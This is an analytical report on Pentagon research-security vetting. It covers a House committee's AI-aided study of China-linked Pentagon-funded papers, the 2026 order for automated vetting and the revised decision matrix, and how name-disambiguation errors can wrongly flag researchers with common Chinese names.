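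At first, such a program might create more work. If 80% of the 27,000 awards were missing a document, it would send 21,600 notices. At ten minutes each, following up would take 3,600 hours, or nearly all the hours the two overseers work in a year. This is a pessimistic estimate, because other components may keep much better records than the Air Force, and the components' grants officers would presumably do most of the follow-up. Those officers would still need time for this, and the authority to delay a payment when a university did not reply.

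## September 2025: a House committee's AI-aided report on Pentagon-funded papers

While the inspector general's evaluators looked for missing forms inside the Pentagon, the Republican-led House Select Committee on China searched for China ties in papers that anyone can look up. It published its results in *Fox in the Henhouse* on 5 September 2025.

### How the committee found the papers

Researchers usually list their employers under a paper's title and name their funders near the end, often with a grant number. The committee took this information from Dimensions, a publications database run by the company Digital Science, for papers published between June 2023 and June 2025. It counted a paper if the authors acknowledged Pentagon "funding or research support" and the work also involved a Chinese institution.

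This can reveal a good deal about researchers' ties to China. In one physics paper, for example, researchers at Brown University acknowledged both Air Force money and a Shanghai talent programme's support for a postdoctoral researcher, so anyone who read the paper could see the tie.

The committee did not explain which judgements a program made and which a person made, so it isn't clear how much of the work AI did. C4ISRNET calls the report "AI-aided", and the database's full name is Dimensions AI. The committee also credited L.J. Eads, the founder of Data Abyss, whose software searched Pentagon contracts for links between university research and China's military, according to The Washington Times (2025). The committee relied mainly on Chinese-language sources to investigate the Chinese institutions and co-authors, so people probably did a lot of the reading.

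The committee then sorted the Chinese partners by whether they belonged to China's "defense research and industrial base". Its definition covers the armed forces, the intelligence services, state-owned arms conglomerates and laboratories with a defence designation. It also covers the Seven Sons universities, seven others linked to the ordnance industry, and the 58 universities that China's defence-industry agency helps to run. Anyone at these universities counts as a defence partner, whatever their field.

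### Checking the headline figures

Some of the committee's figures differ between the report and the press release issued the same day, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (House Select Committee on China, 2025). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, later gave another count in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*.

| | Report | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with Pentagon support and a Chinese partner | About 1,400 | More than 1,400 (press release); about 2,400 (Moolenaar) |
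| Pentagon grants involved | Over 300 | |
| Papers with a defence-linked partner | Over 700, or "just over 50%" | About 800 (press release) |
| Money involved | No total in the main text | More than $2.5 billion (press release) |

In the press release, the $2.5 billion refers to all the papers, including those with no defence-linked partner. The committee counted grants behind papers with Chinese partners, but a grant to an American professor doesn't become a grant to China when a Chinese colleague joins a paper. The Washington Times wrote that $2.5 billion in research had involved "Chinese military-related entities" and that 300 Pentagon grants had "funded Chinese entities", neither of which the committee had shown.

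The committee did not explain in its press release how it reached the total. If it added up the full value of every grant, 300 grants would average about $8 million each. A grant of that size can support years of work and dozens of papers, perhaps only one of them with a Chinese co-author. In that case, the Pentagon spent at most $2.5 billion on the joint work, and probably far less.

Three hundred grants are about 1% of the 27,000 academic awards in the inspector general's report, though the two figures may cover different periods. The committee also could not trace every paper to a grant, because many authors left out the grant number.

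The papers are a poor test of the security reviews the Pentagon adopted in June 2023, even though the committee's search starts in that month. The committee acknowledged that many of the grants were older and that peer review delays publication.

The share of papers with defence-linked partners may also depend more on how the committee defines "defence-linked" than on anything the Pentagon did. *Containment Breach*, a joint study by the House Select Committee on China and the House intelligence committee, covered Energy Department funding over the same two years. It found about 4,350 papers with Chinese partners, of which about 2,200, again roughly half, had defence-linked ones. If the definition covers a large part of Chinese science, other agencies might well find a similar share among the papers they fund.

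### A hypersonics laboratory and other strong cases

Some of the report's 24 case studies are worrying whatever one thinks of the totals. One concerns a Duke University professor of aeroelasticity, the study of how aircraft bend and vibrate in moving air. His research matters for hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. He had contributed to research for the Army, the Air Force and NASA, and had served on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board.

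He was also co-director of a joint laboratory with Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons. The laboratory dates from around 2019, and its researchers have studied shock waves, aerodynamic heating and the dynamics of hypersonic vehicles. Papers cited it as recently as January 2025.

The partnership also trained researchers. In 2013 a faculty member from the Chinese university, who already belonged to a defence laboratory for aerodynamics, joined the professor's group at Duke as a visiting scholar. The titles of some of his projects in China contain "XXX" in place of words, which the committee takes as a sign of classified or sensitive work. Another researcher studied under the professor from 2009 to 2015 and went on to lead Chinese defence projects, including work on how panels vibrate in supersonic flow, a subject close to the professor's speciality.

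The committee concluded that critical American know-how had "likely" gone to China's military. It did not trace any result from a Pentagon grant to a Chinese weapon, and it could not tell whether the professor had been a covered individual on any award. But a military university gains from having a leading expert train its staff, even if he publishes all his work. The joint laboratory's name appeared in the journals, where a reviewer with enough time, or a fairly simple program, could have found it.

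A 2023 paper funded by the Office of Naval Research raises a similar concern. It reports tests of how well thin films of metallic glass, a metal without the usual crystal structure, withstand tiny high-speed projectiles. The researchers came from the California Institute of Technology, Iowa State University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs and produces China's nuclear weapons and had been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2012. But the 2023 matrix only suggested mitigation for such a paper, so the reviewers could have followed the rules and still let the collaboration continue.

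The committee also obtained a document about a 12-year partnership between Wuhan University of Technology, which had recruited Lieber, and an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research. The committee attributes the document to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. According to the committee's translation, the partnership had helped China develop materials for "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment". The document may be a nomination for an honour, in which case its writers had reason to exaggerate. They also wrote that the US Navy used such materials, but that does not show that Navy-funded results had reached Wuhan. Still, they clearly regarded the partnership's military value as an achievement.

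### The two disputed publications

University representatives, speaking anonymously, told C4ISRNET that the committee had misread two publications. The committee declined to comment on either.

One complaint concerns the Wuhan National Laboratory for Optoelectronics, a state-backed centre for laser and optical research with a military department. According to C4ISRNET, the committee wrongly named the laboratory as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, when it had supported only one, which had no American authors or US federal funding.

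The committee instead listed "at least nine research projects" in which Americans had worked with people from the Wuhan laboratory with Navy or Air Force funding, and its endnotes cite nine separate publications. *Roadmap on spatiotemporal light fields* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) is probably the disputed one, because it is the only collection of essays among the nine. It surveys ways of shaping pulses of light in space and time, and has 45 authors and 19 sections, with different authors for each section.

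Three researchers wrote section 5 of the preprint. One has a post at the Wuhan laboratory, and the other two work in Shanghai and South Korea. They thank only Chinese funders. A different group, from Colorado and Spain, wrote section 7 and thanks the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. A database that treats the collection as a single paper has one list of authors and one list of funders, so the Wuhan author appears to have worked on an Air Force project. To avoid this error, someone would have had to match funders to authors section by section.

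It is also wrong to call the laboratory a "sponsor", because Shen and colleagues list it as an author's workplace, not as a funder. The Wuhan body that the section's authors thank is the city's science and technology bureau. If the collection were removed, the committee's case study would still include eight publications that the complaint does not concern.

Another case study may have a similar flaw. The committee cites a 2024 publication on semiconductors as Air Force-funded research by authors from several American universities and China's Xidian University. The publication's title begins with "Special topic on", which journal editors often use when introducing a themed issue. If it is such an introduction, the authors may have edited the issue together without doing joint research.

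The other complaint is about a 2025 paper on single-electron transistors, devices that control current one electron at a time. The committee wrote that the Air Force and the Navy's international research office had funded it, and that its co-authors included researchers from the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. According to C4ISRNET, the US military had not funded the paper, and its authors had only referred to other work that the US military had funded.

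The error here was misreading why a paper mentioned a funder. Authors name an agency in a funding statement because it paid for their work, but they may name the same agency elsewhere because it paid for someone else's earlier experiment. A search for the agency's name finds both kinds of mention, and only the surrounding sentence distinguishes them. Public accounts don't show whether the database, the Data Abyss software or a member of staff made the mistake, and C4ISRNET's article is the only source for the error. If the complaint is right, the whole case study is invalid, because a Chinese military researcher's paper is outside the committee's subject if the Pentagon didn't fund it.

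The two errors amount to about 0.1% of the 1,400 papers or 8% of the 24 case studies, but estimating an error rate would require knowing how many papers the critics checked and how they chose them. The House Select Committee on China has put its data online, so an outsider could compare a random sample of papers with their funding statements. If 5 out of 100 were wrong, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 11%.

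### What the committee asked for and what it got

Moolenaar introduced the SAFE Research Act alongside the report. The bill would bar federal science funding for a project whose leader had a prohibited affiliation with a hostile foreign entity in the previous five years. The committee's summary lists teaching, research, advisory work and "other collaboration" as affiliations. The bill would also bar Pentagon money for any university with an active research partnership with such an entity, although agency heads could grant waivers. Under the bill, a researcher might lose the grant because of errors like the two above, instead of negotiating over mitigation.

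The House Select Committee on China also made 14 recommendations, several in response to problems it had learned about in meetings with Pentagon officials. Components did not share their security assessments, so the Army might review a professor whom the Navy had already checked. Some security offices could not see their own component's grant records. Each component also received proposals through its own system, which the committee said prevented the use of automated tools.

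According to the committee, the under secretary's office aimed to check compliance on about 20% of awards, without prioritizing those that required mitigation. For 27,000 awards, that would mean 5,400 checks, or about 45 minutes per check if the two overseers did them all. The committee wanted the Pentagon to check every award that required mitigation and a random 20% of the rest.

The committee also wanted the Pentagon to prohibit collaboration with any organisation on any US government blacklist. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress had already barred Pentagon-funded collaboration with institutions on the Section 1286 list, but many of the partners in the report were on other lists or on none.

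How much such bans would help depends on what each country gains from working together. China has said in the past that scientific cooperation benefits both sides, according to The Republic's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*. The committee knew of no comprehensive study showing that Americans learn as much as they give away, so it rejected that argument. The lack of a study is a fair objection, but the committee had not measured either side's gains, and a count of joint papers can't show who learned more.

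In January 2026 the House Select Committee on China announced that the Pentagon had adopted three of its recommendations and would assess the damage in selected cases the committee had flagged. Under the recommendations, the Pentagon would deny fundamental research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies, create a shared repository of risk reviews, and look for automated vetting tools. The restriction on awards is much narrower than the ban the committee had asked for, because it covers only one list and limits who can receive an award, not whom recipients can work with.

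Of the 14 recommendations, the closest to calling for automated vetting at the Pentagon is a proposal for a national centre that would take over security reviews from all the funding agencies. Software would make the first pass, and people would analyse the harder cases. The committee also wanted every paper to include the number of the grant that paid for it. This might have made such software more accurate, because a program could check the number against the Pentagon's award records instead of relying on an agency's name. That requirement is not among the three that the committee said the Pentagon had adopted.

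## January to March 2026: the order for automated vetting and the new funding rules

The Pentagon took up the committee's idea about grant numbers, although the committee left it out of its list of adopted recommendations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and under secretary for research and engineering, included it in his January memorandum, "Fundamental Research Security Initiatives and Implementation". Heads of Pentagon components had 45 days to start requiring grant numbers in all publications, according to Northwestern University's *Department of Defense Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*.

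The Department of War (2026) dates the memorandum 7 January. In *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* (2026), the House Select Committee on China dates it 9 December, which may be the date of a draft. A 45-day deadline would have fallen on 21 February if counted from the Pentagon's date, or 23 January if counted from the committee's.

### What Michael ordered

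The job of finding vetting software went to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which was part of Michael's organisation. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had moved the office there in August 2025 to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). One official therefore controls both the rules and the software, which should make it easier to fit one to the other. But the under secretary's office also mediates when a university challenges a refusal, so a university that blamed the software would be complaining to the office that ordered it.

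Michael also ordered a shared repository of risk reviews, as the House committee had recommended. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026) reports that he assigned it to the Science and Technology Protection Program Office. Sternstein describes a "common research grant database" as part of the AI office's task. The repository and the database may be the same system. If they are separate, vetting software would need both, because grant records don't show how reviewers assessed the recipients.

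A repository would save components from repeating each other's work, but it would also spread their mistakes. If a Navy reviewer confused two researchers with the same name, the Army and Air Force might repeat the error without checking it. It's also unclear who may read the reviews. DARPA has promised not to pass its assessments to intelligence or law enforcement agencies, but the Department of War announced that the repository would serve "all DoW components". In the matrix, the Pentagon defines components to include its inspector general and all the defence agencies, some of which do intelligence work. The Pentagon may well intend to restrict access, but if it doesn't, DARPA would find its promise hard to keep.

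The memorandum requires annual spot checks of every fundamental research award that has mitigation measures and at least 25% of the rest, according to AIP. The House committee had asked for 20% of the rest. If all 27,000 awards in the inspector general's report were for fundamental research and 10% had mitigation measures, the Pentagon would have to do 8,775 checks a year, and the two overseers could spend about 27 minutes on each if they did nothing else. If 30% had mitigation measures, the total would rise to 12,825 checks, with less than 19 minutes for each. The March matrix probably increases the share of awards with mitigation measures, so the new rules add to the workload that the software is supposed to reduce.

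Another order was for a "damage assessment" of selected research transactions, including cases from the House committee's reports. It was to begin within 45 days and, by Sternstein's account, last a year. Such an assessment would normally try to establish what a rival had gained, which neither the committee nor the inspector general had shown. In the Duke professor's case, for example, investigators could check whether any method developed with Pentagon money had appeared in the Chinese university's hypersonics research. They would first have to check the committee's facts, since university representatives say the US military did not fund one of the papers. If the Pentagon kept to its schedule, the assessment would end around February 2027.

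Michael also banned research awards to companies on the Section 1260H list, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. According to AIP, the ban also covers entities with "a documented history of patent or intellectual property theft". There is no obvious list of such entities, so someone would have to decide how serious the history must be and what counts as documentation. The Section 1260H list mattered more to professors in March, when the Pentagon applied it to their research partners.

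The remaining measures were more training for security staff and a standard way of reporting foreign support. *Emil Michael Announces Key Actions to Safeguard DOW-Funded Research* (Edwards, 2026) quotes Michael as writing that he hoped to foster "a culture of vigilance and collaboration".

### What "where practicable" leaves open

In its press release, the Department of War described the software task as "identifying and developing" tools for automated vetting and continuous monitoring "where practicable", to "help detect and mitigate" the risks of foreign influence. It said almost nothing else about the software when it announced the order.

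"Identifying" suggests that the AI office might buy or borrow an existing tool, and "developing" suggests that it might build one. The wording would cover anything from a simple name search to a language model that reads CVs in Chinese.

The press release does not specify any data either. The best public guide to the data is the matrix, which points to the sources reviewers already search, from proposal disclosures to social media posts. The Pentagon already holds the disclosures and can ask researchers to correct them. It would have to collect the posts from elsewhere, and it is much harder to be sure who wrote them or what the writers meant.

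The memorandum set 45-day deadlines for the grant numbers and the damage assessment, but there is no public deadline for the software. The phrase "where practicable" would also let the AI office automate only the easy checks, or conclude that a particular check can't be automated. It isn't clear who would judge what is practicable, or how accurate a tool would have to be.

The word "help" implies that people will still make the decisions, and the matrix supports this by leaving the choice of mitigation to officials at "the program level on a case-by-case basis". But an official could make the final decision and still depend heavily on the software, for example by reading only the proposals it flagged. The press release does not say whether someone must examine a flag before it holds up an award, or whether anyone will recheck proposals the software did not flag. The spot checks might catch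 some of those later.

In *Fortifying Technologic Innovation in National Defense*, a commentary from the National Defense University, the defence scholars Giordano and DiEuliis (2026) expected the order's repository and automated monitoring to allow "more rapid detection of suspicious foreign influence and/or IP leakage". They also wanted risk assessment to continue throughout a project instead of stopping after the initial review. Faster detection of foreign ties seems plausible, but a leaked data file may leave no evidence that such a system could detect.

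Michael and officials from the armed services gave little sign of progress when they appeared before a Senate subcommittee in May 2026. According to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), Michael did not mention the vetting software in his opening statement. Chris Manning, an Army research official, said the Army had continued to "improve and expand" its own risk assessment programme. A common system would therefore have to work with the Army's process or replace it.

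### The decision matrix of 9 March

Two months after the memorandum, the Pentagon published a new decision matrix, whose rules any vetting software would presumably have to apply. The changes were to take effect by 8 May, according to the University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix*. Reviewers assess each covered individual on four factors. Under each factor, the Pentagon may be barred from funding the project, required to impose mitigation, or not required to do anything. If nothing in the table below applies, no mitigation is needed.

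| Factor | Funding barred | Mitigation required, looking back five years |
|---|---|---|
| Talent programmes | Signs that the researcher is in a malign talent programme now | Signs that the researcher took part in one, or a co-author who takes part in one |
| Funding | Nothing | Money from a country of concern or a "foreign entity of concern" |
| Patents | Nothing | A US-funded invention that someone patented first in a country of concern, or first in another foreign country without disclosing it; a patent shared with someone from a listed organisation |
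| Listed organisations | Collaboration on the proposed project with a listed organisation or its employee; funding of or to either | A post at a listed organisation, or a co-author affiliated with one |

Foreign money never bars a project under the funding factor, even if the researcher still receives it from the Chinese government. But the Pentagon now requires mitigation for any Chinese funding in the past five years, which closes the 2023 matrix's gap on funding that ended recently.

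The funding factor also covers more than governments, because a "foreign entity of concern" includes any entity subject to the jurisdiction of a country of concern. A grant from a private battery company in Shenzhen would probably count. According to Northwestern University, the Pentagon counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China.

The patent factor can apply to friendly countries too. If a professor developed a sensor with US government money and filed for a patent in Germany before filing in the United States, the Pentagon would require mitigation unless the proposal disclosed the German filing. If the professor filed first in China, the Pentagon would require mitigation even if the proposal disclosed the filing.

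Earlier versions had five outcomes, including "mitigation suggested" and "mitigation recommended". The Pentagon has dropped both, and it now requires mitigation for some ties that used to prompt only advice. For example, if the Americans who co-wrote the 2023 paper on metallic glass apply for new Pentagon money before the paper is five years old, mitigation is now compulsory rather than suggested.

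This could also take decisions at DARPA away from scientists. If the agency still reserves "required" cases for its director and deputy director, they will have to approve the plan for every professor with even one co-author who raises concerns.

Two further bans are not in the table. One bars the Pentagon from funding a university that hosts a Confucius Institute, a centre for Chinese language and culture backed by the Chinese government. The legal definition depends on who pays for the centre, not on its name.

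Researchers also may not use equipment from a listed organisation on a Pentagon-funded project. The wording alarmed universities, which buy equipment for many purposes. According to Northwestern University, Pentagon representatives told them that the ban applies to individual projects and future awards. A laboratory can apparently keep a listed company's camera, then, if it uses an unlisted company's camera for the Pentagon's experiments. A program that read only proposals could miss the use of banned equipment, because proposals don't necessarily name the maker of every instrument.

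### From four lists to thirteen

The 2025 matrix used the Entity List, the Section 1286 list of institutions, the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies and the Treasury's sanctions lists, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*, a law firm's briefing. The 2026 matrix has thirteen "Prohibited Entity Lists". Besides the two Pentagon lists, it includes:

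- two Treasury lists, one of sanctioned people and organisations and one of companies in China's military-industrial complex;
- three Commerce Department lists: the Entity List, a list of military end users and a list of people who have lost their export privileges;
- the State Department's list of parties barred from the arms trade;
- the Federal Communications Commission's list of risky telecommunications equipment and services;
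- the Department of Homeland Security's list under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act;
- telecommunications companies designated under a 2018 law, and semiconductor companies designated under a 2022 law;
- the annex to a 2021 executive order on investment in Chinese military companies.

Officials wrote these lists for different purposes. A clothing manufacturer may belong on a forced-labour list without posing any threat to a physics laboratory. The University of California, San Francisco's *DoD Research Security Requirements* warns researchers that federal lists "do not all carry the same legal or research-funding consequences". For Pentagon research, however, the matrix attaches the same consequences to all thirteen lists. This makes the rule simpler for a program to apply, but a match alone doesn't show a reviewer how dangerous a partner is.

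The lists are also awkward to use. The telecommunications list covers equipment and services as well as organisations. The semiconductor list covers affiliates of the named companies, so a reviewer would need to know who owns whom to apply it properly.

In Section 215 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding universities for fundamental research in collaboration with institutions on the latest Section 1286 list. The Assistant Secretary of Defense for Science and Technology may waive the ban for a particular grant or contract if this would serve national security. The Pentagon itself extended the ban to the other twelve lists, based on Michael's memorandum and an earlier one from December 2022. The matrix describes no waiver for those twelve, although the Pentagon could presumably change its own rule.

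Congress left the SAFE Research Act out of the 2026 defence act after higher education associations opposed it, according to AIP. But within three months of the defence act's passage, the Pentagon adopted something close to the House committee's proposed ban on working with blacklisted organisations, at least for projects it funds. Moolenaar praised the new matrix.

### A shorter memory and the rule on co-authors

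The Pentagon also made the matrix more lenient by cutting the look-back period from ten years to five. An honorary post in Wuhan that a professor gave up in 2018 would have fallen within the period in 2025 but falls outside it in 2026. Hogan Lovells suggests that older activities remain part of the overall assessment, but the matrix does not require mitigation for them.

It's hard to say whether the matrix as a whole became stricter, because more organisations now count, but for less time. This combination can produce odd results, such as requiring mitigation for a scientist who has never joined a malign talent programme but wrote a paper last year with a current member, while requiring none for past membership from a scientist who left such a programme six years ago.

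The rule that co-authorship alone can't justify a refusal gives professors less protection than it seems to, because mitigation is a condition of funding. If a Pentagon component and a university couldn't agree on a mitigation plan, a professor could lose a grant over one co-authored paper, with the failed negotiations as the official reason.

Mitigation for co-authorship may affect many people. Hogan Lovells points out that modern papers have many international authors, some of whom contribute very little, and that the Pentagon has already been asking universities to explain such connections. The survey of light fields in the House committee's report has 45 authors. If one of them worked at a listed institution, the other 44 would all be that person's co-authors, including any who had never been in contact with them.

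### An invented example

Suppose the Office of Naval Research reviews a proposal in October 2026 from an optics professor at an American university. In 2023 she wrote a paper with a scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which is on the Section 1286 list. In 2019 she spent a term there as a visiting professor. She has no Chinese funding or patents, and neither she nor the scientist has joined a talent programme.

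The paper requires mitigation because it is three years old and the professor's co-author still works at an institution listed on the day of the review. The Navy can't reject her for the paper alone, but it must agree on measures with her university. These might be as light as reporting her foreign travel. Officials decide on mitigation case by case, so another professor with an identical paper might face different conditions.

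The visiting post ended seven years ago, so it does not require mitigation. A similar visit in 2022 would have counted as an affiliation. The definition excludes undergraduate and graduate students, so a year of postdoctoral research in Shanghai in 2023 would count but completing a doctorate there would not.

Now suppose her proposal names the Shanghai scientist as a partner who will make some of the samples. The Navy cannot fund it without a waiver from the assistant secretary, however useful or harmless the samples are. She could remove the scientist from the project and resubmit, but she would again need mitigation for the paper.

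The ban on collaboration covers only research "identified in the fundamental research project proposal". It would not apply if the professor and the scientist were writing about an unrelated subject with other funding, although the resulting paper would require mitigation. Michigan State University gives its faculty the same interpretation in its *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*.

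If she published nothing more with anyone at a listed institution, the paper would stop mattering in 2028. The matrix does not specify whether the five years run from the day a journal accepts a paper, the day it appears online or the date on the printed issue. These dates can be months apart, so someone would have to choose one before a program could count the five years.

### What a program could check

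A program could do much of the work in this example. It could search the thirteen lists for Shanghai Jiao Tong University, subtract 2019 from 2026, find the 2023 paper in a publications database, and detect that it was missing from the professor's disclosures. Universities already do some of this before they submit a proposal. Michigan State University tells its faculty to run a "restricted party screening", a search for collaborators, institutions and companies on the prohibited lists. Matching names correctly is harder than it sounds, but whether two names refer to the same person or organization has a definite answer.

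It is harder to determine whether a collaboration is active. The program could find the Shanghai scientist's name in the proposal, but the professor might have named him because he will make samples, because he once lent her a detector, or because she disagrees with his theory. Only the first case would bar the project. A language model could probably sort out most of these cases from the surrounding text, but it couldn't discover a partner the professor had deliberately left out.

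A program could recognise the six talent programmes that the Pentagon lists by name. Someone would have to read the contract to judge whether any other programme was malign, and the contract may be in China. The matrix also covers co-authors' talent programmes, which makes the task harder. If a professor had worked with 100 people in five years, reviewers would in principle need to know about the private arrangements of all 100.

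The matrix partly avoids this difficulty by relying on "indicators", which fall well short of proof. According to its notes, a line in a CV can be enough, or an acknowledgement in a paper that lists the researcher and the programme. Software is good at finding such lines, but it could misread whom an acknowledgement concerns. A Brown University paper, for example, thanked a Shanghai talent programme for supporting a postdoctoral researcher. If software attributed that support to the wrong author, it could produce an indicator of current membership, and current membership bars funding. A person should therefore read the acknowledgement before it is used as an indicator.

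Reviewers must also watch for "a pattern of material omissions". A program can count what is missing from a form, but to decide whether three missing honorary titles are a pattern, and whether any of them matters, a reviewer needs some idea of why the researcher left them out.

### Why an old tie can become a problem later

The Pentagon tests old ties against the lists as they stand "at the time of review". Suppose a chemist published a paper in 2024 with a colleague at a Chinese university that was on no list, and the Pentagon listed the university in July 2026. A review in June 2026 would have required nothing, but any review from October 2026 until 2029 would require mitigation, even if the two chemists had not spoken since the paper came out.

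There is a reasonable argument for judging old papers by the current list. The Pentagon may add a university because it has learned what the university was already doing, which would make an old paper more worrying than it seemed. Reviewers also don't have to reconstruct what thirteen lists contained on a particular day in 2024. But the chemist could not have known that the university would be added. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, worried that the government would hold universities liable for partnerships older than the list (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*). Mitigation is milder than liability, but it raises the same complaint about fairness. UCSF tells its researchers not to rely on old copies of the Section 1286 list, which helps with new partnerships but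 not with papers already published.

The matrix requires mitigation if a co-author is "affiliated with an entity on any Prohibited Entity List at the time of review". This could mean that a list now includes the organisation where the co-author worked when they wrote the paper, or the one where they work now. On the second reading, a professor in Ohio could need mitigation because a former student who did all the work in Ohio has since taken a job at Fudan.

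Northwestern University and Michigan State both advise professors to list the institution where such a student did the work, not the student's new employer. This should help if reviewers go by the affiliation on the paper, but not if a program looks up where every co-author works today, which would be easy to add to a monitoring system. The choice between printed and current affiliations could affect thousands of researchers, and a software designer might make it without realising.

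With continuous monitoring, the Pentagon would see such changes much sooner. Several government departments maintain the thirteen lists and revise them at different times, and a program could recheck every award after each revision. But the Pentagon wrote the matrix for proposals. If a research partner's university is added to a list halfway through a three-year grant, the matrix doesn't specify whether the Pentagon must stop paying, negotiate mitigation or wait for the next proposal. Section 215 covers money "obligated or expended" to make an award, and lawyers could argue about whether that includes the third year's instalment.

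## How software screens researchers, and where it errs

The Pentagon has not described its vetting system, so outsiders can't say how it works or how often it is wrong. But such software generally follows the same few steps, and researchers have measured how well several of those steps work.

### From a disclosure form to a flag

Suppose the Air Force is checking Wei Wang, a hypothetical chemist who teaches in Ohio. The software gathers papers, patents and lists of restricted organisations and compares them with Wang's disclosure. NIST, the federal standards agency, lists public sources for such checks, including the US government's combined screening list, an Australian think tank's tracker of Chinese universities that do military research, Google Scholar, Web of Science and LinkedIn.

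Many people can share a name, so the software next has to decide which papers by a "Wei Wang" are the chemist's. It then extracts the affiliations and funders from those papers and matches each to a known organisation, whatever the spelling or language. Then it can apply the rules. If a 2023 paper lists the chemist at Fudan University and the disclosure doesn't mention Fudan, the software raises a flag. It may also rank the flags, for example by how serious the tie is and how certain the match is, before passing them to an analyst.

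An early mistake affects every later step. If the software credits the chemist with another Wei Wang's paper, it can read the affiliation correctly, find the university on the right list and still flag the wrong person.

The records may also be incomplete. OpenAlex, a free index of the world's research, takes some of its records from CNKI, China's largest database of academic papers. Some of these records name only a paper's first author, according to *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025). If the chemist in Ohio were the second author of such a paper, software that relied on OpenAlex would miss the collaboration.

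### Telling one Wei Wang from another

To decide whether two papers under the same name have the same author, a program looks for other things the papers have in common. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests one such method on 65,241 papers from Chinese physics journals. The program checks in turn whether the two papers share a co-author, list similar affiliations, are very close in content, or are linked by a citation from one to the other. It treats the two authors as the same person as soon as one check succeeds, and as different people if all four fail.

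Two physicists called Wei Wang at the same large university would pass the second check, and the program would treat them as one person. A physicist who moved to a new university and a new subject might fail all four checks and end up listed as two people. Specialists call the first error lumping, which in security screening gives a researcher someone else's ties. They call the second splitting, which hides a researcher's own ties.

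She and colleagues ran the program once with names in Chinese characters and once in pinyin, the standard spelling in Roman letters, which international databases mostly hold. They then compared its decisions on 80 pairs of names with the judgement of two native speakers. All of the program's merges were right with characters, and 95.3% were right with pinyin. It found 80% of the true matches with characters and 82% with pinyin.

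The pinyin result was two wrong merges out of 43, which is consistent with a true error rate of about 1% to 16%. The test was also easier than real screening because the two names in every pair had identical Chinese characters, which left out people whose names match only in pinyin. In the full collection, 81,177 different names in Chinese characters became 68,601 in pinyin.

A screening system would probably use the author profiles that large databases have already built. Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, compared the profiles in OpenAlex and Dimensions (the database used for the House committee's report) with the records that 30 research institutions keep of their own staff's papers. The institutions' records confirmed 50.4% of the papers that OpenAlex credited to their researchers and 69.6% of those in Dimensions. Some unconfirmed papers may be credited correctly but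 not yet recorded by the institution. Porter works for Digital Science, which makes Dimensions, and so has an interest in the comparison, but even in Dimensions about 30% of the credits were unconfirmed.

Some profiles are plainly wrong. Porter counted 137,947 profiles in OpenAlex and 4,166 in Dimensions that each spanned more than 40 institutions, which is hardly possible in one career. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) mentions an OpenAlex profile for a "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications, equivalent to one a day for 52 years.

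Most profiles may still be accurate. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 OpenAlex authors, in which the checkers were certain that 96 of the profiles contained only the author's own papers. This fits Porter's results if the errors are concentrated in a minority of names. Porter looked separately at researchers whose names were hard to tell apart from a co-author's, about 2% of those with OpenAlex profiles. OpenAlex credited them with an average of 647 works each, compared with 91 for everyone else, and the institutions confirmed only 36.4% of the works credited to this group.

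Splitting is a particular problem for continuous monitoring, because a program that tracks a professor's known profile will miss any new paper that the database files under another one. Porter looked at the papers that researchers' reliable Dimensions profiles gained in a year. OpenAlex credited 79% of them to the same researchers and put about two-thirds of the rest under newly created profiles. In the reverse test, Dimensions credited 96% to the right researcher.

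### Why people with common Chinese surnames get more wrong flags

The 100 most common Chinese surnames cover about 87% of the population, according to She and colleagues. Chinese names also usually lack the middle name or initial that helps to distinguish one John Smith from another, and many different given names have the same spelling in pinyin.

Kim and Diesner (2015), in *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks*, studied the crude method of identifying authors by surname and initials. In biology, people with Asian surnames, many of them Chinese, made up 17% of authors but 62% to 69% of those the method misidentified. This implies that they were roughly eight to eleven times as likely as other authors to be misidentified.

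Using full names prevents many wrong matches. *A Knowledge Graph Embeddings based Approach for Author Name Disambiguation using Literals* (2022) examined 50 wrong matches and found that most involved Asian authors with common surnames, such as "Li Y" and "Wang J". Requiring full names to match would have removed all the errors in the sample, but it can't separate two people who are both called Wei Wang.

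Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, sampled 900 authors each from China, the United States and Europe and looked for identifiers in Clarivate's Web of Science database that covered more than one person. They found 40 in the Chinese sample, 5 in the American and 171 in the European. They don't explain the European figure, and they relied on language models to tell people apart, so some of the errors may be in their own reference data. Because they grouped authors by country and not by name, their results can't show how the database treats Americans with Chinese names, who are most at risk from a Pentagon screening error.

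For researchers with common Chinese names, the errors are also more likely to suggest a tie to China. If a program confuses a John Smith in Ohio with a namesake, the namesake probably works in another English-speaking country, and the error adds a harmless affiliation. Most of Wei Wang's namesakes work in China, and a merged profile with dozens of Chinese affiliations may well include an institution on the Section 1286 list. A professor who has never worked outside Ohio could then be flagged for a tie to a Chinese military university.

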